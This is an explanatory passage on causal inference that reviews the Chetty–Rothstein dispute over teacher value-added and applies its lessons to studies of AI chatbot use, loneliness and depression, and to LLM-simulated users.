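ΔA is the change in a grade's average test result from one year to the next, ΔQ is the change in its teachers' average value-added, and Δu is the change in everything else that affects results. The researchers calculated each teacher's value-added without data from either year, so that a class that happened to test well could not raise both ΔA and ΔQ.

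Averaging over the whole grade removes the effect of sorting between its classrooms. If a principal gives a new teacher the most promising fourth-graders, the other fourth-grade teachers get fewer of them, and the grade's average does not change.

The estimate of λ was 0.974, with a standard error of 0.033. That implies forecast bias of 2.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the confidence interval excludes anything above 9.1%. This estimate is far more precise than any from the experiments.

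The precision depends on the assumption that changes in a grade's teachers are unrelated to changes in whatever else affects its results. The assumption would fail if, for example, a neighborhood became richer and its school started to attract both better-prepared pupils and better teachers. Chetty and colleagues consider this unlikely from one year to the next, because few families move when one teacher leaves, and teachers often come and go for reasons such as maternity leave or a spouse's new job.

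They also looked for signs that the pupils had changed. Using tax records, they predicted pupils' results from their parents' income, age, marital status, home ownership and retirement saving. When the staff's average value-added rose by one point, these predicted results rose by only 0.004. In middle schools, where different people teach math and English, better math teachers did not noticeably raise English results. An influx of stronger pupils would probably have raised both.

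### A failed check in North Carolina

Rothstein repeated the analysis on North Carolina's public schools, using 7.1 million test results from grades 3 to 5 between 1997 and 2011. Nearly half of the state's schools are rural, and its pupils are very different from those in New York, the original city. (Chetty had confirmed the city's identity as an expert witness in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over teachers' job protections in which Rothstein testified for the other side.) The main result was still very similar. Rothstein compared grades within the same school and year and estimated λ at 1.030, with a standard error of 0.021.

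He then replaced pupils' current results with their results from the year before. This was a placebo test like his earlier one, so the slope should have been zero. It was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.021. Grades that gained higher-scoring teachers were also gaining better-prepared pupils.

Kane, Staiger and Andrew Bacher-Hicks found the same pattern in Los Angeles, and Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff confirmed it in New York. The estimates below all adjust for the calendar year but do not restrict comparisons to the same school and year, which is why North Carolina's main figure is higher here. Standard errors are in brackets.

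| | λ, main estimate | λ, only grades with a score for every teacher | Slope for previous year's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.974 (0.033) | 0.990 (0.045) | 0.226 (0.033) |
| North Carolina | 1.097 (0.022) | 1.081 (0.043) | 0.231 (0.021) |
| Los Angeles | 1.030 (0.044) | 0.973 (0.048) | 0.268 (0.039) |

λ in North Carolina fell from 1.030 to 0.933 when Rothstein adjusted for the change in pupils' previous results, and to 0.889 when he used pupils' gains over the year as the outcome. Both estimates were clearly below 1.

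He traced much of the problem to teachers without scores. The method ignores data from the two years it compares, so it cannot score a teacher who taught in only one of them and in no other year. Chetty and colleagues had dropped these teachers and their classes from the main analysis. Stronger pupils tend to get teachers with higher value-added. Leaving out a good teacher with a strong class therefore lowers both the average value-added of the staff and the average result of the pupils, although nothing has changed in the school. This brings back the effect of sorting between classrooms, which averaging over the grade was supposed to remove.

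Rothstein therefore put the missing classes back and gave their teachers a score of zero, which is the score of an average teacher and the one shrinkage produces when there is no information about a teacher. His estimates of λ then ranged from 0.83 to 0.90, depending on how he adjusted for pupils' preparation, and he settled on about 0.85. Chetty and colleagues had done the same in one of their own checks and got 0.877 for New York.

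To calculate the size of the errors in individual scores from a forecast bias of 15%, Rothstein needed the correlation between errors and true effects, which cannot be estimated from the teacher moves. If the correlation is zero, the variance of the errors is 10 to 20% of the variance of teachers' true effects. If it is −0.3, the figure is nearly 35%. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the errors are larger relative to the true effects than these percentages suggest. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.14, errors with 10 to 35% of the variance have a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.08. Rothstein estimates that such bias would produce a misclassification rate of around 25% in teacher evaluations, even in a best case. If he assumes nothing about the correlation, the errors could have anywhere from 4 to 100% of the variance of the true effects.

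### The reply

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied to Rothstein's comment in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*. They accepted his calculations but rejected his interpretation of them.

On missing teachers, they pointed to the grades in which every teacher had a score, where λ is close to 1 in all three places. They also argued that zero is a bad guess for a missing teacher's score, because teachers in the same school tend to resemble one another. The correlation in New York was about 0.2, so if a teacher with a value-added of −0.10 leaves and the replacement has no score, the best guess for the replacement is −0.02, an improvement of 0.08. A researcher who enters zero predicts an improvement of 0.10. Results then rise by less than predicted, and the scores look biased even though they are correct. In a simulation with accurate scores and a fifth of teachers missing, entering zero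 produced a λ of about 0.93.

Rothstein had anticipated both points. He thought a correlation of 0.2 was too low to cause serious trouble, and he objected that the grades with complete data made up less than a third of the total and gave imprecise estimates. The simulation suggests he was too optimistic about the correlation, since an error of 0.07 is about half of the bias he reports. The standard errors in the complete grades are between 0.04 and 0.05, small enough to make 0.85 look unlikely for those grades. They might still differ from grades with higher teacher turnover.

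Chetty and colleagues also argued that the check on previous results would fail even if teachers' moves were unrelated to pupils' preparation. As in their earlier objection to tests that use past results, the cause is a lucky year that raises scores in several grades at once. Suppose a school has such a year in 1993, and a fifth-grade teacher whose value-added score it inflated leaves after 1994. Her replacement comes from another school, so the average value-added of the fifth-grade staff falls. The fifth-graders' results from the previous year also fall, because the 1994 class took its fourth-grade test in the lucky year and the 1995 class did not. The two changes are related, but the pupils are no less able. When Chetty and colleagues simulated schools with such shocks and randomly assigned teachers, previous results had a slope of 0.138, very close to Rothstein's 0.144, while λ was correctly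 about 1.

Some teachers also move up a grade with their pupils, so they did affect the previous year's results. In New York, leaving these teachers out reduced the slope for previous results from 0.171 to 0.052. Leaving out all teachers who changed grades within a school reduced it to 0.031. The estimate of λ, originally 0.957, was 0.923 with the first exclusion and 0.968 with the second.

For his best evidence against this explanation, Rothstein predicted pupils' results from characteristics such as race, disability and eligibility for free lunches, which a lucky year cannot change. The predicted results also rose when higher-scoring teachers arrived, with a slope of 0.035 and a standard error of 0.009. This rise might instead come from classes missing from the data, since the slope fell to 0.001 when he put them back. Chetty and colleagues had found no such relationship when they used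 parents' characteristics in New York.

The remaining disagreement is about whether to adjust for pupils' previous results. If a grade's previous results are higher because its pupils are more able, the advantage will persist, and the new teachers will get credit for it unless researchers adjust. But if the pupils just had a lucky year, the advantage will vanish, and adjusting for it will take credit away from the teachers. Chetty and colleagues note that multiplying Rothstein's slope of 0.144 by the usual persistence of results, 0.675, gives 0.097, which is exactly how much λ fell when he made the adjustment. The algebra of regression guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence for either side.

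Comparing different groups of moves is more informative. Chetty and colleagues found one version of their analysis in which the relationship with previous results disappeared. If that relationship had reflected real differences in ability, λ should have fallen to about 0.83 in this version, but it was 0.942. This is the strongest point in their reply, and it makes lucky years a better explanation than changing pupils for most of what Rothstein found in previous results.

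### What the two sides agree on

The two sides' estimates are fairly close. Rothstein writes that forecast bias is "not as large as might have been feared", since his earlier simulations had allowed for bias of up to 40%. Chetty and colleagues say that every study of teacher moves finds that at least 86% of the differences between teachers' scores reflect real effects, although a few of Rothstein's estimates are slightly lower. They consider the difference between 86% and 96% unimportant for deciding whether evaluating teachers by value-added could help pupils.

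They also concede that their method does not measure the errors in individual teachers' scores, which could be even larger than Rothstein supposes. A school system can therefore tell fairly well whether hiring higher-scoring teachers will help pupils on average, but nobody has established how often the low scores that could get a teacher dismissed are wrong. Rothstein adds that if such errors depend on which pupils a teacher gets, teachers will have a reason to refuse classes that would hurt their scores.

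### When users change assistants without choosing to

Researchers who compare AI assistants after adjusting for users' starting points can check their estimates in the same way, by finding people who switched assistants because of someone else's decision. In the earlier example, neither assistant affected loneliness, but the adjusted scores implied that B made people six points lonelier than A did. Suppose the company behind A shuts it down and moves all its users to B. The scores predict that these people will become six points lonelier. Their loneliness doesn't change, so λ is zero and forecast bias is 100%.

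Forced upgrades, in which a company retires one version of a model and moves its users to the next, are probably the most common events of this kind. The researcher has to assume that users' outcomes would have stayed on the same course without the upgrade. That is doubtful if the new version arrives with a price rise or at the start of the school year. If the company upgrades some accounts a few weeks before others, the researcher can use the later group as a comparison, as long as the company did not choose the order by how people used the product or how they were doing. The researcher must also follow everyone who had the old version, including those who quit. Dropping them would bring users' choices back into the comparison, much as dropping classes did in North Carolina. Even then, the researcher learns only how the effects of the two versions differ.

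An outage compares having an assistant with not having it, at least for a few hours. The comparison assumes that the assistant did not fail on a day that was already unusual for its users. But servers are more likely to fail when demand is high, and demand may be high because thousands of students have essays due. A damaged cable that cuts off one region would be a better test than an overloaded server. Some users will also open a rival assistant during the outage, so the researcher is partly comparing two products. Even without these problems, an outage measures the effect of a sudden interruption. A programmer who had planned the afternoon around an assistant may get less done than one who never had it. A few hours are also too short to affect loneliness or skill very much.

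When an employer switches to another supplier's assistant, the change can last for years and affect the entire staff. Researchers could compare these employees with staff at similar firms that kept their supplier, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That assumption would be wrong if the firm chose a cheaper assistant because sales were falling, since falling sales also affect workloads and morale. The comparison would be more convincing if a parent company imposed one contract on all its subsidiaries, regardless of how each was performing. Some employees will keep using the old assistant on their phones, so researchers should start with the intention-to-treat effect on the whole workforce.

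In all three cases, the dispute over teachers suggests two precautions. Researchers should calculate the assistants' scores without data from the periods just before and after the change. They should also check that the people affected did not change in other ways, preferably using facts that did not go into the scores, such as age or occupation.

The number of events may be a greater limitation than the number of users. Chetty and colleagues had tens of thousands of comparisons between one year's grade and the next, so a flu outbreak or a change of principal in one school hardly affected the result. An upgrade that moves ten million people at once is a single event, and anything else that happened that week could explain the result. A researcher would need many such changes, involving many assistants, to estimate forecast bias with any precision. Even then, a λ close to 1 would only mean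 that the scores were right on average, and the scores of the two assistants an employer is choosing between could still be wrong.

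## Comparing people who use AI more with people who use it less

Few researchers have a forced upgrade or an outage to study, so most compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it less. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues made both this comparison and a randomized one. They detected no effect of the conditions they randomized, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end.

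### Minutes that nobody assigned

The study randomly assigned participants to type or talk to the chatbot, but they chose how long to use it. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. A participant who falls out with a close friend in the second week will probably talk to the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot has no effect on her. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much of the initial difference between heavier and lighter users (though less if the questionnaire is noisy). That adjustment can't account for events after the first day, such as the falling-out.

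Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, criticize the trial on these grounds. They think lonelier people probably simply used the chatbot more. They also argue that the researchers should have analyzed each person's change in loneliness instead of the final score adjusted for the initial one, but this would have made little difference. The coefficient on initial loneliness was 0.877, so the adjustment already subtracts about 88% of the starting gap. If heavier users began two points lonelier, on a scale from 8 to 32, analyzing changes instead would move the estimate by (1 − 0.877) × 2, or about a quarter of a point.

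The example of a very lonely participant who improves from 32 to 22 also undermines the argument it was meant to support. If the average stayed at 18, the regression would predict a final score of about 30 for someone who started at 32. The actual score of 22 is much better, so this participant's heavy use would shift the regression's estimate in the chatbot's favor.

Ophir and colleagues' main objection, that the trial didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, is still valid. Cathy Mengying Fang was herself wary of people treating the result as an effect of more use, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. But Ophir and colleagues are less strict about evidence of benefit. They doubt that five minutes a day could make anyone lonelier, yet they present as the trial's main lesson that participants were less lonely afterwards.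 Five minutes a day is just as little time to produce a benefit, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether participants would have become less lonely anyway.

Controlling for how long people chose to use a chatbot can also bias a randomized comparison. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report from the same trial that voice was associated with better well-being "when controlling for usage duration". If voice added five minutes a day to everyone's use and had no other effect, people who talked for ten minutes would have typed for only five, but the analysis would compare them with people who typed for ten. If people inclined to longer use are lonelier, voice would appear to reduce loneliness. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the people within them who used the chatbot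 for the same amount of time.

A trial can randomize dose directly, for example by limiting a random half of participants to five minutes of use a day and asking the rest for twenty. The researchers then compare the groups as assigned, regardless of how much people actually used the AI. A gentler method is to send a random half a daily reminder. If the reminder raises daily use from 6 minutes to 11 and the final loneliness score by half a point, the estimated effect is 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1 points for each additional daily minute, among people whose use responds to reminders. This calculation assumes that the reminder affects loneliness only through minutes of use. A reminder that asks "How are you feeling today?" could violate that assumption by affecting loneliness directly. Fang and colleagues' random assignment to voice or text can't be used to estimate the effect of minutes, because voice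 may change how a conversation feels as well as how long it lasts.

### ChatGPT's heaviest users

OpenAI can measure use from its own logs, which is more accurate than asking people to remember it. In a companion study to the trial, Phang and colleagues used language models to check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. No human read the conversations. The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. It compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice messages on at least one day.

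The classifiers detected more emotional content in power users' conversations, but the survey differences were smaller. In November 2024, 1,743 power users and 2,333 others answered a questionnaire. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did, and they were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality.

These comparisons use group averages and don't account for how the two groups felt before they took up ChatGPT. Another problem is that one day of exceptionally heavy use made someone a power user for the rest of the study. Some people may have talked for hours that day because something had gone badly wrong.

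The survey was also voluntary, as Phang and colleagues point out. It appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who never opened the website could not answer. If contented heavy users closed the pop-up and troubled ones filled it in, the survey would exaggerate the difference between the groups. It is just as possible that troubled heavy users were the ones who closed it, in which case the survey would understate the difference.

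Some outcomes overlap with the amount of use. Someone who depends on a chatbot for emotional support will use it often, almost by definition, so a correlation between heavy use and dependence is weak evidence that use causes dependence. Loneliness and time spent with friends are better outcomes in this respect, because a person can use a chatbot heavily without being lonely.

### Following the same people for a year

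Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At any one time, 26% to 30% of them used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

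Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated or less connected used chatbots more four months later. Greater chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation later, but not weaker social connection. They measured emotional isolation with a single question.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, Elizabeth Dunn explains this by saying that social connection is closer to a lasting self-image, which a chatbot would not easily change. Measurement error could produce the same pattern. A single question measures isolation only roughly, so adjusting for the answer could leave a false relationship with chatbot use, as in the example of the two assistants. Adjusting for the broader measure of social connection would leave a weaker false relationship. Asking several questions about emotional isolation would help separate the two explanations.

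Folk and Dunn also asked about major events, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. Breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not an increase in chatbot use, which is some evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation. But a list of events would miss a slow estrangement from friends, which could increase both chatbot use and isolation.

The timing is also imprecise, because each survey asked about the previous four months as a whole. Someone who became isolated in the first month and turned to a chatbot in the third would report both in the same survey. If the isolation then deepened, the chatbot use would appear to have come first.

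*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had already chosen a companion product. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using it. The researchers measured how far chatbots had become part of people's daily lives, and how much people used them for companionship and confided in them.

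None of these measures at the start directly predicted well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later use. But they did find indirect relationships. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive use a year later went with lower well-being. The size of an indirect relationship is the product of the coefficients along its path. For example, people whose later use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation less of in-person time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Through this path, one standard deviation more intensive use went with well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower (0.17 × 0.14), which is a very small difference.

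The multiplication estimates an effect only if chatbot use changed in-person time and in-person time changed well-being, and the surveys cannot establish that. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, in-person time and later well-being in the same survey. People who became unhappy during the year may have withdrawn from their friends and talked more to Character.AI as a result. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier does not rule this out.

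The word "sustained" in the paper's subtitle is also misleading. The model compares people who started with the same level of use, so any difference in their later use comes from how much their use changed. The paper therefore links lower well-being to use that rose, or fell less than other people's, and a bad year could cause both. Everyone in the sample had signed up for Character.AI, so the study cannot compare them with people who never did. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also dropped out.

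Other samples show the opposite association. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. The survey was done only once, so it can't establish the direction of cause either. AI may relieve loneliness among older people, or the most isolated of them may not use it because they have nobody to show them how.

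### A trial emulated from survey data

Target trial emulation is a more disciplined way to use such data. Researchers first describe the randomized trial they would like to run, specifying who may take part, which treatments they would compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome they would measure. They then find the closest match to each part in existing records. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used this method with three waves of an American survey from June 2024 to January 2025. The treatment was using generative AI at least several times a week, and the outcome was a later score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

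When researchers write down the trial, they have to fix the treatment before follow-up begins. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, people's minutes of use accumulated during the same month that their loneliness was changing, so a bad week could increase both. In the emulated trial, people reported how often they used AI in the first survey, so how they felt in December could not affect that answer.

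Existing records cannot supply the random assignment, so researchers usually imitate it with weights. Suppose younger adults are more depressed than older ones and also use AI more, but AI has no effect on depression:

| | Frequent AI users | Everyone else | Average depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 younger adults | 40 | 60 | 8 |
| 100 older adults | 10 | 90 | 4 |

Frequent users average (40 × 8 + 10 × 4) ÷ 50 = 7.2, and everyone else averages 5.6. To remove this false difference of 1.6 points, the researcher weights each person by 1 divided by the probability that someone of that age would be in that person's group. Each younger frequent user counts as 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 people, and each older one as 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. After weighting, each group represents 100 younger and 100 older adults, and both average 6. The method works equally well for any characteristic that the survey recorded,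 but it doesn't adjust for unrecorded characteristics unless they are related to the recorded ones.

In their main weighted analysis, Perlis and colleagues detected no effect: frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than other people, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. The same team's earlier study, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people once and found that daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. After adjustment for social and demographic factors, daily users scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, according to HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms*. People who used AI several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher, though one would expect a larger difference than for daily users if each additional use did harm.

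Perlis and colleagues, quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, suggest that sorting may explain the earlier association. The figure of 1.08 lies well outside the new interval, but the two studies made different comparisons. The earlier one compared daily users with people who never used AI, while the emulated trial compared frequent users with everyone else, including people who used it once a week. If AI did cause depression, the second comparison would show a smaller difference. Some frequent users had also probably been using AI for months before the first survey, so any early effect would already be part of their starting score.

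The greatest weakness is that only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first survey, or 16.3%, returned for follow-up. Suppose the estimate of −0.18 is exactly right for them. Frequent AI use could still raise depression by a full point on average across the original sample if it raised it by 1.2 points among those who did not return:

*0.163 × (−0.18) + 0.837 × 1.23 = 1.0*

People who become depressed may stop answering surveys, so those who return may differ from those who drop out. Researchers can give more weight to people who returned but resemble those who dropped out. This corrects for differences recorded at the start of the study, but it can miss reasons for leaving that arose later.

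The interval would be consistent with serious harm to some users even if no one had dropped out. An average increase of 0.59 points could mean that one frequent user in ten scored 5.9 points higher for depression and the rest did not change. Each severity level on the PHQ-9 spans about five points, so a 5.9-point increase could move someone from mild to moderate depression. The interval also includes an average improvement of almost a point.

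Perlis and colleagues tested whether the effect differed between groups by using causal forests, which repeatedly divide people by their recorded characteristics to find where the estimated effect differs most. They found no significant variation. But if frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them were in the follow-up, too few to reveal a small group whom AI had harmed. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people, but conclude that AI is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms "among most US adults". However, the average effect could also be near zero if symptoms worsened slightly in most people and improved more in the rest.

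### When the user is a language model

Simulation seems to avoid both dropout and sorting. A researcher instructs a language model to play a user, such as a 30-year-old man, and has this simulated user talk to one assistant. The researcher then starts again with the same instructions and a different assistant. This looks like the experiment Holland considered impossible, in which the same person receives both treatments.

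*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two simulated men may not be the same person. A short description leaves almost everything about the man open, and the model fills in the rest from whatever it reads next, including the assistant's messages. Changing the treatment can therefore also change who receives it. In one illustration, the model may play a serious athlete if a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and a less active man if the coach speaks more generally.

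Let L be the written description, X everything about the person, including what the description leaves out, A the assistant and Y the outcome. For a given description, the average outcome in the simulation is:

*E[Y | A, L] = Σ<sub>X</sub> E[Y | A, X, L] × P(X | A, L)*

The last term is the probability of each kind of person. In a real randomized trial it would be P(X | L), without the A, because being assigned a coach cannot change who someone already was. Language models learn mostly from records of people who chose their own circumstances, and in those records athletes are more likely to have technical conversations about exercise. The model reproduces that association when it fills in the missing details.

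Suppose athletes rate any coach 5 out of 10 and less active people rate any coach 7. If the simulated user is an athlete in 80% of simulations with the technical coach, that coach's average rating is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. If the figure is 30% for the general coach, its average is 6.4. The general coach seems one point better, although the two are equally good. Running more simulations would estimate this false difference more precisely but would not remove it.

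To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues use a placebo test much like the one with children's height. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about something that no assistant could have changed, such as race. They then add up the differences between the two distributions of answers and halve the total, which gives 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the example, a question about whether the man had been an athlete before he met the coach would give ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Small samples produce some difference by chance, so a value slightly above 0 does not by itself indicate a problem. Lin and colleagues found evidence of such shifts in several major families of language models.

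To reduce this bias, they ask the simulated users in both conditions about a trait missing from the description, such as how often they exercise, then choose one of the answers at random and add it to the description for both conditions. This substantially reduced the bias when the trait was closely related to the treatment and the outcome. Less relevant traits gave inconsistent results and sometimes made the bias worse. Even adding a relevant trait doesn't guarantee an unbiased result, because telling a model that a man runs twice a week differs from finding a real man who does.

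The problem could affect simulations of long-term use. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12,960 days of conversation, in 30-day runs, between six AI models and imaginary users aged 3 to 29. It found that short tests made the models look safer than longer ones did. The study scores the safety of the AI model's behavior. That score is less exposed to the problem than a simulated child's own report would be, but the child's messages still influence the model's behavior. If a warm model leads the simulator to play a needier child, that model faces a harder test than the others. Because the simulated child's mood is supposed to change over the month, a researcher checking for drift would have to look at something that should stay fixed, such as whether the child has a sister.

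## Test scores and adult outcomes in the teacher studies

The studies of AI users described so far lasted about a year at most. Education researchers have followed pupils into their late twenties. They found that most of a good teacher's effect on test scores soon disappears, but that teacher's pupils are later more likely to go to college and seem to earn more. If both findings are right, a gain in test scores can indicate a lasting effect even if the gain itself fades.

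### How quickly test gains fade

Fade-out is the decline of a measured effect after the treatment ends. *The Persistence of Teacher-Induced Learning* (Jacob, Lefgren and Sims, 2010) estimated from North Carolina school records that three-quarters or more of a teacher's effect on test scores fades out within a year. According to BYU News, 87% of the gain vanished in reading and 73% in math, leaving about a fifth on average. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) used a sample large enough to track New York pupils for longer, and found that the effect shrank to about 25% of its original size after three or four years and then appeared to level off.

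Pupils forget some of what they learn, and part of the original gain probably didn't come from knowing the subject better. A class that has drilled the format of this year's test will do better on that test but not much better on next year's. Some teachers may also have cheated. Earlier research had linked cheating to classes whose scores jump one year and collapse the next, and Chetty and colleagues found this pattern unusually often among the 1% of teachers with the highest value-added. They left these teachers out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimated long-run effects by 10 to 30%, because they had very little effect on their pupils' adult lives.

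### College and earnings

Chetty and colleagues matched about a million New York pupils to federal tax records. Employers report wages and colleges report tuition directly to the tax authorities, so the records also cover people who never file a return. The researchers compared pupils who had different teachers in a single grade, adjusting for earlier test results and background. The table gives the estimated effect of having a teacher with value-added one standard deviation higher for one school year between grades 4 and 8.

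| Outcome | Average | Effect of the better teacher |
|---|---|---|
| In college at age 20 | 37.2% | +0.82 percentage points |
| In college for at least four years between 18 and 22 | about 25% | +0.79 points |
| Annual earnings at age 28 | about $21,300 | +$350 |
| Teenage birth (women only) | about 13% | −0.61 points |
| Saving in an employer's retirement plan at 28 | about 20% | +0.55 points |

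A study that followed these pupils only to age 21 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about earnings. At that age, the pupils of better teachers earned less than others, probably because more of them were still studying. From 23 they earned more, and the gap grew up to age 28, the oldest age with enough data.

The researchers also used the earlier method of following a grade's results when its teachers change. A rise of one standard deviation in the staff's value-added increased college attendance by 0.86 points (standard error 0.23), almost exactly the estimate in the table. The increase appeared among the pupils the new staff taught, and not in the years before or after. For earnings, this method was too imprecise to be useful, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $581 a year to a gain of $665. The earnings estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences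 between pupils.

The estimated effect of better teachers on adult earnings is larger than the fade-out of test score gains would suggest. A teacher one standard deviation better raises end-of-year scores by about 0.13 standard deviations. Among pupils with similar backgrounds and earlier results, scoring one standard deviation higher on a test is associated with earnings about 12% higher at age 28. Multiplying the two gives about 1.6%, close to the estimated effect of 1.65% (1.34% after adjusting for parents' characteristics). But only a quarter of the score gain lasts. If only that part mattered, the effect on earnings should be closer to 0.4%.

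Perhaps teachers who raise scores also teach things that later tests don't measure, such as patience or good work habits, and employers pay for those. Or perhaps the estimate is too high, because high-scoring teachers tend to get pupils whose families would have helped them into better jobs anyway.

Even if the estimate is correct, it describes the kind of teacher who gets high scores. As Rothstein points out, it doesn't measure the effect of getting the same teachers to raise their scores. A teacher could raise scores by drilling last year's questions without gaining whatever makes high-scoring teachers good for their pupils.

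### How $350 a year becomes $250,000 a classroom

The best-known number in this research is the estimated gain from replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% for value-added with an average one. Chetty and colleagues put it at about $250,000 per classroom. They started with the average American's lifetime earnings, which are worth about $522,000 at age 12 if one discounts later income at 3% a year after inflation and wage growth. They took the smaller estimate of a teacher's effect, 1.34%, and assumed that it would stay the same for a whole working life. Teachers in the bottom 5% are on average 2.063 standard deviations below the mean, so replacing one for a year gives each pupil:

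*$522,000 × 1.34% × 2.063 ≈ $14,430*

For an average class of 28.2 pupils, that comes to a gain of about $407,000, but only for the first class. Teachers change over time, and some of those dismissed would have improved, so the gain averaged over the classes of the next ten years is about $250,000 per class, or almost $9,000 per pupil.

This figure assumes a school district knows each teacher's true value-added. If the district had to rely on three years of test results, it would sometimes dismiss the wrong people, and the gain would fall to about $184,000. The calculation also leaves out costs, such as additional college tuition and the higher pay teachers would want in return for less secure jobs.

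Sampling error alone makes the $250,000 figure very uncertain. The 1.34% corresponds to $286 a year with a standard error of $88, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $114 to $457. The rest of the calculation only multiplies this estimate, so the $250,000 could be anywhere from about $100,000 to $400,000 even if every assumption holds.

### Rothstein's objection

Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina, using high school records because he had no data on adult earnings. Using the same method as Chetty and colleagues, he found that a teacher one standard deviation better was associated with a 0.60 percentage point increase in the share of pupils planning to attend college. When he adjusted for the average characteristics of each teacher's pupils, the estimate fell to 0.36. The estimates for his other four outcomes, including graduation and high school grades, also shrank.

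The two sides adjust for background differently. Chetty and colleagues estimated the influence of background by comparing pupils of the same teacher, and subtracted it from adult outcomes as they had from test scores. They then compared teachers without further adjustment. But comparisons among one teacher's pupils may not capture how much a school full of poor families differs from a school full of rich ones. Family income strongly predicts who goes to college but predicts a single year's progress on tests much less well. Sorting could therefore leave the value-added scores almost unbiased and still distort the estimates of teachers' effects on adult outcomes. In North Carolina, schools whose teachers had higher value-added scores did have fewer poor pupils.

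Chetty and colleagues themselves found that sorting biased the scores when they tried to score teachers directly by their pupils' later earnings. So pupils are sorted to teachers partly for reasons that affect their earnings but aren't in the records. The estimates in the table are right only if those reasons are unrelated to teachers' value-added on tests.

In their reply to Rothstein, Chetty and colleagues argue that his adjustment can remove real effects along with the bias. If ambitious parents find out which teachers get children into college and request those teachers, the pupils' backgrounds are partly a result of the teacher's quality, and adjusting for them understates the teacher's effect. Rothstein accepts that this could happen, but he thinks it would explain his results only if parents chose teachers in a very particular way.

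He also used changes in teaching staff and found an increase of 0.61 points in college plans. This fell to 0.41 (standard error 0.24) when he adjusted for pupils' previous test results. He concludes that the most credible estimates cannot be distinguished from zero. That is true, but the 95% interval around 0.41 runs from −0.06 to 0.88, which includes New York's estimate of 0.86. The two sides also dispute this adjustment when the outcome is test scores, since previous results may reflect a lucky year.

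The evidence on college is fairly strong for New York. Two methods gave almost the same result, adjusting for parents' characteristics reduced the estimate only from 0.82 to 0.71, and better-off families did not arrive at the same time as better teachers. The evidence on earnings, and therefore the $250,000 figure, is weaker because only one of the methods could measure earnings and Rothstein's objection is to that method.

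### What a test score misses

Teachers may affect their pupils' futures in ways that have little to do with tests. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, calculated a second kind of value-added for ninth-grade teachers from their pupils' absences, suspensions, course grades and progress to the next grade. Teachers' effects on this behavior were only weakly correlated with their effects on test scores, and they better predicted which teachers' pupils would finish high school.

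In Education Next's *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson describes teachers' effects on non-cognitive skills as ten times more predictive of longer-term success in high school than their effects on test scores. An earlier version of the paper, Jackson (2016), reports that using both kinds of measure more than doubles the predictable share of teachers' long-run effects. Some of this advantage may come from the non-cognitive measures being closer to the outcome, since failing ninth grade directly sets a pupil back from graduating and a low test score does not.

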